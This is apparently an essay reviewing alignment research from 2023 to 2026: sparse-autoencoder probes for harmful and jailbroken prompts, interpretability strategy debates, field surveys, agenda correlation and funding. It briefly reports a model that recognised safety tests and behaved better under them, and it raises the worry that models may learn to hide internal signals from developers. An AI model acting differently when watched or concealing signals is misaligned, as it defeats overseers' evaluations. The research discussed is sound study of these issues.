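A low reconstruction error doesn't prove that an SAE's latents match the concepts a model uses, because nobody has a list of those concepts to compare them with. So in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team tested SAEs on a task that matters in its own right, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful.

The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples how to weight and sum the numbers in an activation. The team compared it with probes limited to one or a few latents. They expected the limited probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with so few concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

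They collected harmful and harmless requests for Gemma 2 9B and disguised some of the harmful ones with jailbreaks, wordings meant to trick a model into complying. They also made some harmless prompts look dangerous, for example by asking how many words a harmful request contained. This produced 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and used jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

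- The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training examples, 1.0 on the validation examples and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.
- Probes that used a single latent did much worse and failed to fit even the training examples.
- Probes that used about 20 latents fitted the training examples and coped with new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.
- Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

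The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations. With the original SAEs, performance fell by about 0.001 on the training examples and 0.048 on the unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the SAEs had discarded relevant information.

The test understated what SAEs can do in one respect. The team had learned from the latents that only the harmless dataset contained questions, and it removed such clues before the final comparison. Otherwise the linear probe might have learned to treat a question mark as a sign that a text was harmless. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) showed in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods can find such flaws in datasets too. They also tested SAE probes on a wide range of datasets and found that they rarely beat ordinary methods.

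### The change of course

Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it, though they still thought SAEs were useful for exploring a model or a dataset. The team moved to other agendas, including studying what changes inside a model during fine-tuning and how to interpret models that reason at length.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended the lesson to all interpretability research. It recommends that every project find a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger safety goal, and try the simplest methods first. The team aims to learn within two weeks whether a direction shows promise, and to drop it if not.

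Its main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0 per cent for misaligned behaviour on existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Jack Lindsey's team of five used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. SAEs did no better than this method.

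Korznikov and colleagues later found more evidence for doubting SAEs. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions so that they could check how many an SAE recovered. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be true of real models, four SAE designs reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions. The best recovered 43 per cent.

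They then trained SAEs on real models while keeping part of the network close to random values, or fixed at them.

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| How well explanations of latents predict their activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying text from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to a model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that researchers had spent years improving scores that a largely random network can nearly match. They don't prove that SAEs learn nothing, because the partly random networks could still learn in their non-random parts. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* supports DeepMind's remedy and argues that the field should also judge explanations by what people can do with them.

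Others think DeepMind drew the wrong lesson. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability methods require more resources than methods that ignore a model's internals, so judging both by the same task scores will eliminate work that improves understanding but doesn't immediately raise scores.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, was more optimistic in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, also from December 2025. In 2022 researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's group could explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, although it had to train new models designed to be easier to interpret. He thinks this kind of understanding is more likely to carry over to future systems than methods that merely seem to work.

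One reader replied that no human could fully understand a large model, but still wanted the field to support most of this work. Another worried that if developers use a simple internal signal to correct a model, the model may learn to hide that signal, which would limit what pragmatic methods can achieve. These are reasons to support both approaches, and hardly anyone in the exchange wanted everyone to work on just one.

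Research on SAEs has also continued, though with stricter comparisons. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares its probes with probes that use the full activations or 20 randomly chosen latents. Keeping some people on an agenda after influential negative results is roughly in line with Zollman's model of the ulcer researchers.

### Whether the crowd was wasteful

The case for having many researchers on the same agenda is that it took several teams to reach a conclusion. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results weren't enough to justify the change. They were persuaded partly by failures that other projects reported on different tasks, including removing knowledge from a model and steering its behaviour. A single failure might only mean that the team had picked the wrong task.

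The many researchers in this agenda also built the resources that its critics used. Korznikov and colleagues relied on a publicly available training library, models and set of benchmarks, most of which a small team in 2023 would have had to make itself.

On the other hand, the decisive tests were small, and people could have run them sooner. Google DeepMind admits to "significant tactical errors" and thinks it would have progressed much faster in 2024 by using proxy tasks than by measuring reconstruction error. In the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, it learned little about whether SAEs could make activations interpretable. In February 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* still noted how few negative results researchers had published. A companion post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, describes how SAEs repeatedly looked promising but lost their advantage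 once the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative.

The need for several tests doesn't justify hundreds of people either. Suppose a researcher gives SAEs an 80 per cent chance of being a major advance, and a test is twice as likely to fail if they aren't. One failure lowers the estimate to 67 per cent, two lower it to 50 and four to 20. Four teams of five could run those tests. The tests would need to be reasonably independent, and the actual ones were less independent than they appear, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both DeepMind's study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues.

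Three kinds of evidence would help to decide between the two views:

- Someone could repeat DeepMind's test with SAEs from every stage since 2023. If the gap behind linear probes was always about the same, the work on better designs told people little about the main question, and an early test would have been enough. If the gap shrank steadily, an early failure would have been misleading.
- Research groups could publish how much time they spent on improving SAEs and how much on testing whether they were useful. A very uneven split would suggest that the field had the wrong priorities, whatever the number of people.
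- Researchers could say which results changed their minds, and when. If most of them would have dismissed a negative result in early 2024 as a sign that SAEs needed more work, a smaller field might have found the answer sooner without acting on it.

Nobody seems to have collected this evidence. DeepMind's admission makes the second view more likely for the early period, when extra tests would probably have helped more than extra people working on designs. This doesn't mean that interpretability as a whole has too many people, and DeepMind found it hard to tell whether the more ambitious work is overcrowded.

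### The argument that researchers choose tractable problems

In December 2024 John Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he called a postmortem. He argued that most alignment researchers choose problems they can make progress on instead of the ones likely to decide whether humanity survives. He compared them to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that's where he can see.

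Wentworth thought this could happen even if nobody intended it. In his example, Alice spends a few months on the problem in ARC's stolen diamond story, realises she has made no progress, and moves to another subject. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets modest results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, most of the field ends up on easy problems, whether or not those matter. Wentworth also thought that newcomers tend to shy away from a hard problem within seconds of seeing no way to begin, and then find reasons to work on an easier one.

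He blamed recruitment through effective altruist student clubs. He thought progress on the hard problems usually takes about as much technical knowledge as a postdoctoral physicist has, and he wanted people with that much knowledge to form a community largely separate from the existing one.

In a reply to Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment*, Gao agreed that much ordinary alignment work addresses problems because they are easy rather than because they matter, but thought Wentworth was wrong to write off the entire field. He compared Wentworth to the language researchers who dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching long after the networks had started to work. Gao argued that most work in any field is poor and that a few people make progress anyway. Wentworth answered that in alignment the poor work was also the most popular. Gao replied that this had been true of AI too, where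 many academics disliked GPT-2 and almost nobody noticed an important early paper on scaling.

Gao uses the comparison to defend the field, but it is also a reason to support a range of agendas. AI progressed despite its fashions because some people were working on the unpopular idea. If everyone had followed the fashion, having a few good researchers wouldn't have helped.

Wentworth agreed with Gao about interpretability. He said that its culture was closer to what he wanted, and that it might plausibly solve the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as seemed to be left. He therefore criticized interpretability, the most crowded agenda, less than everyday work on making current models behave.

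Other readers objected to other parts of the argument:

- Work that shows no results for years is very hard to fund, because funders can't tell it apart from work that will never produce any.
- Theory has few reliable ways to show whether it is leading towards anything useful.
- MIRI's decision to give up may have convinced many people that all similar theoretical work was hopeless, which would explain the crowding without any fear of hard problems.
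- Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, whose ILIAD conference Wentworth had praised, mocked him for dismissing work he hadn't followed closely.

One reviewer disliked the post and thought much of what Wentworth condemned was sensible, since people should prefer problems they can make progress on. A more favourable reviewer found his account of recruitment and of shying away from hard problems insightful, but doubted that researchers must always aim directly at the central problem.

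The history of SAEs fits Wentworth's account of Bob quite well, because reconstruction error was easy to reduce but was a poor guide to whether the method worked. But DeepMind's remedy is for researchers to get feedback quickly and drop what isn't working, whereas Wentworth thinks quick feedback leads people away from the hard problems. A field with several agendas can try both approaches, provided funders don't judge both by what they produce in two weeks.

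### What researchers think of the field's coverage

In spring 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, recruited almost entirely through posts on LessWrong. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that most didn't think current research was on track to solve alignment before AI reaches general human-level ability. Most also didn't think existing agendas covered the range of plausible approaches well. AE Studio later said that fewer than one in ten, or at most about 12 people, believed that today's methods would solve the core problem in time.

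The respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, and least enthusiastic about theory. They thought the field's coverage was poor but still preferred its most popular work. These views are compatible, since a person can think interpretability is the best single agenda and still want other people to try something else. AE Studio suspected that researchers preferred this work because it offers quick, measurable and prestigious results. Wentworth made a similar argument later that year.

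The survey has limits. Only about 40 per cent of the respondents had been involved in alignment for two years or more, although 18 per cent led or helped to lead an organisation. AE Studio promised to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent and gave $3,720, which suggests that only about 93 met its definition of an alignment researcher. The company also promotes neglected approaches, so it had an interest in the answer. The survey took place before DeepMind's negative results, and opinions of interpretability may have changed since.

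No one seems to have surveyed a similarly broad group with the same questions since. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety*, a poll of the field's leaders, complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, asked them to read memos in favour of some of those views, and then polled them. The commenter guessed that the people invited represented about 30 per cent of thinking on existential risk. If that is right, their agreement is weak evidence of what the rest of the field believes.

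### Seventy agendas with shared assumptions

Even a long list of agendas can contain few really different ideas. Arb Research labels many of the entries in its 2025 survey with problems from a standard list of 13, adapted from one that the researcher known as davidad wrote in 2023. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) counts how many agendas address each problem:

| Problem | Agendas |
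|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may fail in new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligent system can fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligent system can hack software supervisors | 13 |
| Nine other problems | 0 to 8 each |

An agenda can have several labels, and there are 128 labels in all. The three most common problems account for 62 per cent of them. By the effective-number formula given earlier, the labels are spread about as widely as if they were divided equally among 6.6 problems. No agenda is labelled with the problem that any plan for preventing a catastrophe may be too complex for people to understand.

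Two agendas can address the same problem in different ways, so these counts don't prove that they would fail together. Shared assumptions are more worrying. Arb Research gives a single theory of success for its two entries on iterative alignment. Both assume, among other things, that a model won't develop goals of its own during training, that it will learn roughly human concepts, and that training it towards good behaviour will also steer it away from bad behaviour. If any of these assumptions is badly wrong, the work under both entries could fail.

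Much of the field also depends on the broader assumption that dangerous AI will look fairly similar to today's language models. Google DeepMind expects this to be true if dangerous AI arrives soon, and points out that anyone who expects something very different should be less excited about nearly all experimental safety research, which would include interpretability, evaluations and control.

A formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose there are *K* agendas, and the correlation between the results of any two is *r*, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together. The average of *K* correlated results varies as much as the average of a smaller number of independent ones, and that smaller number is

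*effective number* = *K* ÷ (1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*)

With 70 agendas and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 70 ÷ 14.8, or about 4.7.

| Correlation | 10 agendas | 70 agendas | 150 agendas | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 70 | 150 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The effective number of agendas cannot exceed 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.2 it can't pass 5, however many agendas the field opens. Doubling the number of agendas from 70 to 140 would add only about 0.1 to the effective number, while halving the correlation among the original 70 would raise it from 4.7 to 8.9. On this measure, a funder does far more good by finding agendas with different assumptions than by adding more of the same kind.

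Nobody has measured *r* for alignment, and 0.2 is only an illustration. The analogy also has a deeper fault. The formula describes the average result, but a field with rival agendas mainly cares whether at least one succeeds, and the correlation alone doesn't determine that. Suppose each agenda has a 10 per cent chance of success. A correlation of 0.2 could arise in at least two ways:

| | At least one of 10 succeeds | At least one of 70 succeeds |
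|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 65% | 99.9% |
| All depend on one assumption with a 36% chance of being true | 34% | 36% |
| There is a 20% chance that all share the same fate, and otherwise they are independent | 54% | 82% |

The second and third rows have the same correlation and therefore the same effective number, but 60 more agendas add almost nothing in the second row and 28 percentage points in the third. A funder would need to know why agendas tend to fail together, as well as how often.

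The formula also assumes that every pair of agendas is equally correlated, but in practice some share nearly everything and others very little. In the second row, adding one agenda that doesn't need the common assumption would raise the chance of at least one success from 36 to 42 per cent, even if that agenda had only a 10 per cent chance of success. Adding another 80 agendas that did need the assumption would make no noticeable difference.

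Correlation between the outcomes of complementary agendas can be helpful. If a plan needs two parts that each have a 50 per cent chance of working, it succeeds 25 per cent of the time when the parts are independent and 50 per cent of the time when they always succeed or fail together.

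## 2023 to 2026: the cost of coordinating many small groups

Agendas with different assumptions make a field less likely to fail all at once, but they also mean more groups must keep up with one another. Software engineers have argued about this coordination problem for half a century. Fred Brooks, who had managed development of an IBM operating system, described it in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*.

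### Brooks's law

Brooks's law is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In his example, three programmers have four months to do 12 person-months of work. The first quarter of the job takes two months instead of one, which leaves nine person-months of work and two months to do it. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them, so only two people make progress that month. Five people then have one month to do the remaining seven person-months of work. Dividing the job again and testing the combined work take more time, and Brooks estimated that the project would finish as late as if nobody had joined.

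Training costs rise in proportion to the number of newcomers, but the cost of communication can rise much faster. Each of *n* people could talk to *n* − 1 others, so counting each pair once gives

*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

possible pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs and 50 people make 1,225.

Brooks admitted that his law was an outrageous oversimplification. He thought the number of people a project can use depends on how many independent tasks it contains. Twice as many people can reap a field of wheat in half the time, because they don't need to confer. Pursuing rival alignment agendas is fairly similar, because a theorist and an interpretability team can each work for years without consulting the other. A plan like UK AISI's for debate is more like a software project, because its parts have to fit together.

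The best test of the law comes from open-source software, where anyone can see who changed which line. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) covers 201 projects with teams of 2 to 1,711 people. It estimates that doubling a team lowers its members' average output by 22 to 30 per cent, so twice as many people produce only 1.4 to 1.56 times as much. In the duplication formula used earlier, that corresponds to a *λ* of about 0.5 to 0.6. People also produced less when more of their work involved changing other people's code.

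Other researchers have found the opposite. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) reported that output in open-source projects grew faster than team size. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study that found the same in projects with fewer than 20 contributors, although the benefit began to shrink beyond ten people. Gote and colleagues blamed much of the disagreement on badly chosen data, since at least 96 per cent of the projects in their source were inactive, tiny or the work of one person. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated their main analysis with four data-collection tools and found a negative relationship every time.

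The result is probably right for large teams, but most alignment organisations are in the size range where the studies disagree. Team size alone explained less than 15 per cent of the variation in output, and some small teams produced thousands of times as much per person as others. A researcher can also change a lot of code without learning anything about alignment.

### How many groups would minimise the talking

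Splitting a field into groups removes conversations within groups and adds conversations between them. Suppose that every pair of people in the same group must confer, and so must every pair of group leaders. If *n* people form *g* equal groups, the number of pairs is

*n*(*n*/*g* − 1) ÷ 2 + *g*(*g* − 1) ÷ 2

The first part is the number of pairs within groups, which falls as *g* rises, and the second is the number of pairs of leaders, which rises with *g*. The total is smallest when *g* is about the cube root of *n*²/2.

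| Headcount | Pairs if everyone confers | Best number of groups | People per group | Pairs that confer | Pairs per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | 11 | 5 | 144 | 3 |
| 600 | 179,700 | 56 | 11 | 4,450 | 7 |
| 3,000 | 4,498,500 | 165 | 18 | 39,300 | 13 |

The best number of groups rises with headcount to the power 2/3, so *a* is about 0.67 if each group has its own agenda. Even in the best arrangement, the coordination burden on each person grows with the field.

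This calculation is only an illustration, because its result depends on invented assumptions. The 56 groups in the table are close to McAleese's figure of 67 active organisations in 2025 by coincidence. If a conversation between leaders takes eight times as much effort as one within a group, the best number of groups for 600 people falls from 56 to 28. If each leader needs to talk to only one in eight of the others, it rises from 56 to 113.

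The calculation also counts the burden of talking but not the benefit. If leaders never had to confer, it would give the lowest total for 600 people working alone. It leaves out the resources needed to set up each group and the effect of papers, which let one person inform hundreds of others without meeting them. It is most relevant to complementary agendas, whose leaders have to check that their parts fit.

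### What small groups pay for

A group of five researchers needs contracts, a payroll and accounts, just as a group of 50 does. Some grantmakers give only to registered public charities, and Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety* calls setting one up "complex, expensive and time-consuming". Ashgro sells an alternative, fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives a project's grants and does much of its administration. Ashgro typically charges 5 to 10 per cent of a project's revenue, so a group with $145,000, the amount Timaeus started with, would pay between $7,250 and $14,500.

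Timaeus uses Ashgro as its fiscal sponsor, and Timaeus's director has praised the service. Convergence Analysis offers outside teams a similar arrangement in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. Sponsorship seems to have solved much of the administrative problem at a modest price, though projects that share a legal entity also share some of its legal risks and bad publicity.

Management is harder to buy. One commenter on *How to accelerate your new EA organization* thought that most executive directors of such organisations had never managed anyone. This is only one person's impression, but such inexperience would matter in alignment because the director of a small group is often also its research lead. Learning to run an organisation takes time away from supervising research, and research leads are already scarce.

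Small groups may also lose access to the models they want to study. Resolution, which combined researchers from Timaeus and UK AISI, expects AI companies to withhold some of their newest models from outside groups that haven't invested heavily in security. A large organisation can spread that expense over several agendas. Resolution also thinks separate groups exchange ideas too slowly. If they share their progress every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have only six chances to build on one another's work. Resolution was explaining why it wanted to be large, so it had a reason to emphasise the disadvantages of small groups.

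### Different maps of the same field

Groups that work separately also describe the field differently. Arb Research organised its 2024 survey mainly around whether work aimed to control AI systems or to understand them. According to *Methodology*, the main division in 2025 was between black-box work, which deals only with a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box work, which uses its internals. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 list of research priorities from an international group of researchers, divides the field into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them after release.

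Arb Research's survey puts an interpretability tool for detecting deception and a behavioural test for it in different parts, but both could count as risk assessment in the Singapore Consensus. Smaller categories also vary. McAleese gives agent foundations its own category, while Resolution lists it under game theory. McAleese puts LawZero, which is developing Scientist AI, under "miscellaneous", but Resolution groups Scientist AI with debate as a way of supervising very capable systems.

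None of these choices is wrong, but a funder looking for neglected work will find different gaps depending on which list she reads. Arb Research asked an AI model to revise its categories to fit the year's papers and also tried grouping the papers automatically, but neither attempt worked well.

The field's vocabulary causes similar trouble. Some academics call the ability to direct a model's behaviour "steerability", so Arb Research had to search for that word as well as "AI alignment" and "AI safety". Searching for "alignment" also returned irrelevant papers about matching sequences, which the compilers had to remove.

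Phrases can put people off as well as mislead a search. *An alignment journal coming soon* announced a new journal, and a commenter thought that wording such as "key bets" and "counterfactually positive impact" would make ordinary academics feel the post wasn't meant for them. The founders replied that they were trying to address both insiders and the wider research community, and that the wording was mostly how they tended to talk.

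### Isolation from academic machine learning

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a broader complaint about the field's distance from universities. Transformer is a publication about AI whose main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also largely supports the community the article criticises. The article reports that some researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, are frustrated with newcomers to interpretability. They think the newcomers pay too little attention to mainstream academic work and so "reinvent" existing methods.

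Redwood's violent-fiction project, which a critic compared to earlier work at Meta, may be an example of duplicated research, though Transformer itself doesn't give any examples. Researchers who don't know about earlier work can lose months repeating it, and may also miss why others gave it up.

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked alignment researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. He reported three common answers in 2023:

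- everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them;
- they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers;
- they were busy and nobody wanted to do it.

The first answer is the most worrying, because a small circle of colleagues is likely to share the author's blind spots. Transformer also quotes researchers who compare studies of scheming to the ape-language research of 50 years ago, in which scientists' hopes influenced how they interpreted the animals' behaviour. These researchers pointed out that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the scheming papers. They took the danger seriously and wanted stricter methods.

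The distance between alignment researchers and academia has causes on both sides. Krueger said that until recently, most academics dismissed alignment as a fringe subject. Academic publishing is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considered a very long time in AI, and that overworked reviewers increasingly leave the reviewing to ChatGPT.

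Some researchers think forums are better than journals. In a reply to *Publish or perish*, someone who had moved from neuroscience to publishing on LessWrong called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown" compared with getting comments on a post. They also pointed out that experts discuss journal articles in private, while anyone can follow an argument in the comments. These are good arguments for the speed and openness of forums, but they are less convincing about quality, because a post gets careful comments only if the right people happen to read it.

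Researchers have also disagreed about whether academics can contribute much. In a discussion of *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, one person saw universities' supply of senior researchers as a major advantage, since alignment lacked people to train juniors. Another replied that senior academics wouldn't necessarily have anything useful to teach about safety. They may both be right, because an experienced professor can teach someone to design an experiment or check a proof without being able to judge whether the result matters for alignment.

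In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety researchers collaborate with AI ethics researchers, who concentrate on present harms such as discrimination. In 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between two safety authors or two ethics authors. Nobody seems to have measured the gap between alignment groups and academic machine learning.

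That figure makes the divide look wider than it is. Judging from their separate results for each community, Roytburg and Miller left out collaborations involving authors who publish on both subjects. Such authors make up 51 per cent of those with at least two papers. Another of their measurements shows a smaller gap. A chain of at most five co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of safety and ethics authors, compared with 21.5 per cent when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random.

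The two communities' results are also hard to compare. Safety researchers usually attack a model to find dangerous failures, while ethics researchers audit it for bias in the setting where people use it. A model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other, and neither result would help predict the other.

The same data suggests that safety isn't entirely cut off from academia. Roytburg and Miller classified 2,874 of the papers as purely about safety, and most of the conferences they covered were mainstream. Their definition is broad, though, and includes people who may never have heard of the groups on McAleese's list.

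### Attempts to bring groups together

Shared tools have probably helped most with coordination. Public software and benchmarks for sparse autoencoders made it easy for both critics and supporters to test the method. But the benchmarks also let groups compare scores for years without learning whether the method worked.

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Each company could then compare its models with the other's on the same tests. Small groups benefited less because they don't have comparable models to exchange.

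Consensus documents and annual reviews make it easier to find out what others are doing. Arb Research sorted through more than 3,000 links for its 2025 survey and asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best. It also looked for published criticism of each agenda, but found that detailed technical criticism was fairly rare. A newcomer can use the survey to learn who works on what, but often not whether the work is good. Arb also expects the field to outgrow a list compiled by hand.

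The planned Alignment journal is meant to supply some of the missing criticism. It would pay each reviewer roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, and one reviewer would write a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. The founders expect reviews to cost about $3,000 per paper. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so reviewing would add 1.5 to 6 per cent to that cost.

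The journal's founders tried a cheaper version at a 2025 conference in the ILIAD series, for about $850 per paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer follow-up questions. The founders hoped to start taking submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. They didn't plan to publish replications of experiments at first, so the journal would do little about groups not checking one another's results.

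Meetings are easier to organise than journals, and FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research, runs a series of them for people from companies, universities and governments. Its *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports more than 200 attendees. Attendance doesn't show whether any of them began working together afterwards, and the organisers don't seem to have published figures on that.

Sharing a building gives people more time together than a workshop does. Resolution's founders say they learned how their agendas fit together by working closely. Timaeus's theory might show when in training a developer could best influence a model, while UK AISI's work on supervision might show what behaviour to aim for. The example is useful, but it comes from people who chose to merge. According to Transformer, however, having funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings encourages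 groupthink.

### The case for leaving groups alone

Weak coordination can protect independent thinking. In Zollman's model, groups that saw fewer of one another's results were less likely to abandon a good idea too soon. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* also argues that a healthy field needs independent teams to test different assumptions. Even rediscovery has some value, because a group that unknowingly reaches a known result has replicated it. But the field benefits only if someone notices the replication, which is less likely when the two groups use different words for the same thing.

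Alignment researchers seem to have too much contact with each other and too little with outside experts who might correct them. Many share friends, funders and offices, which makes them likely to agree about what matters. More meetings among the same people wouldn't fix this. One reader of Transformer suggested that researchers keep contacts in universities, companies and less sympathetic circles, and earn some income from unrelated work so that they don't depend on one kind of funder.

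Groups can also share administrative services such as payroll without their research becoming more alike. Sharing software carries a slightly greater risk, because people tend to run the experiments that their tools make easy. A shared funder or research director has much more influence over which ideas people keep pursuing. Small groups could therefore save most of their administrative costs while keeping their research independent, which weakens the argument that the field needs fewer groups to reduce overheads.

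Resolution is trying to get the advantages of size without losing the independence of small teams. It believes that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and that small teams succeed partly because they have distinct cultures and little need to coordinate. Its research directors are therefore supposed to have substantial freedom over their direction and hiring, although they all report to Geoffrey Irving. Resolution acknowledges that the pressure towards uniformity could affect its own staff too.

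## 2025 to 2026: funders seed new agendas and scale established ones

Resolution can plan to be large because Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave it $160 million in 2026. In 2025, Open Philanthropy and UK AISI each ran an open call that spread a smaller sum over many projects.

### Two open calls

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered to spend about $40 million on technical safety research within five months. Applicants began with a 300-word summary and could ask for anything from credits for using AI models to money to start an organisation. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) lists 21 research areas, so the funding would average about $1.9 million per area.

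Open Philanthropy marked eight of the areas as favourites, including control, experiments on models that pretend to be aligned during training, and practical uses of interpretability. It set a high bar for three others: conceptual work on the risks, new model designs that would be easier to understand, and "entirely new research agendas" for aligning superintelligent systems. It advised applicants to avoid those three if they could work on something else.

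Open Philanthropy also warned that the current approaches might all be inadequate, which is the usual reason for wanting new agendas. The high bar may still have been sensible, since most proposals for new agendas are probably weak and few people can pick out the good ones. But a call with these rules will mostly send people into existing agendas. It did encourage alternatives to one crowded approach, sparse autoencoders, by asking for other ways to find concepts inside a model.

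The call closed on 15 April 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025), staff accepted revised proposals until 15 July but expected to reply slowly, because most staff had moved on to later stages. There seems to be no breakdown of the money by area, so it's hard to tell whether the call started any new agendas. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, Jake Mendel (2025), a grantmaker on the team, expected the team to give over $140 million that year, but that total includes support for established organisations.

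UK AISI launched its own call, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with £15 million (about $20 million). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. By February 2026, other backers had raised the fund to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that and said its money wouldn't influence the choice of projects.

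UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, or at most 7.5 per cent, and the average grant was about £450,000. The winners came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

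UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists separate questions for each academic discipline, so specialists can look for problems that suit their expertise, while Open Philanthropy had grouped its areas mainly by what might go wrong with language models and how to study it. The 60 projects include work in mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the economics of rules and incentives to study how to control AI systems, including what developers might gain by making a system forget things. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make models more predictable. Another grant went to LawZero for Scientist AI.

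This is roughly what PIBBSS does, but with far more money. The history of biomedicine gives some reason to expect newcomers from other disciplines to widen the field. But a single project isn't yet an agenda, and most of the 60 projects will probably need a second grant and more people before they become agendas that anyone can test properly.

Nelson's cheap early look is useful only if someone later expands the promising projects and closes the rest, and that follow-up is now in doubt. The government had promised a second round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later announced, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely that year. The institute still expected to make other academic grants. Geoffrey Irving and several colleagues from the team that ran the project had left to start Resolution. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described the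 team's work at UK AISI as a bet on growing the field, and said Resolution would put more of its effort into automating research.

### Larger grants from one funder

Coefficient Giving's spending has grown much faster than the number of researchers. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals depend heavily on what they include.

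| What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment and oversight projects, as Transformer counted them | about $12M | – | – |
| All grants by the technical safety team | $40M | over $140M | – |
| Technical safety, security and efforts to grow the field | $168M | $351M | over $1B expected |

The bottom row includes a good deal of funding for work other than alignment research, such as a 2026 grant of $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. But the technical team's grants rose from about 24 per cent of the wider total in 2024 to about 40 per cent in 2025, so research funding seems to have grown faster than the total.

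The wider funding total should rise about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while headcount on McAleese's curve grows by less than half in two years. Coefficient has encouraged its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and offer higher salaries, so an agenda can now receive several times as much money without gaining many people.

Resolution's $160 million grant is Coefficient's largest for AI safety so far. At the Alignment Project's average, the same money would have paid for about 265 projects. Resolution had hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first and wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years of its launch. The grant works out to $2 million to $4 million per planned job over its lifetime, though much of it will pay for computing.

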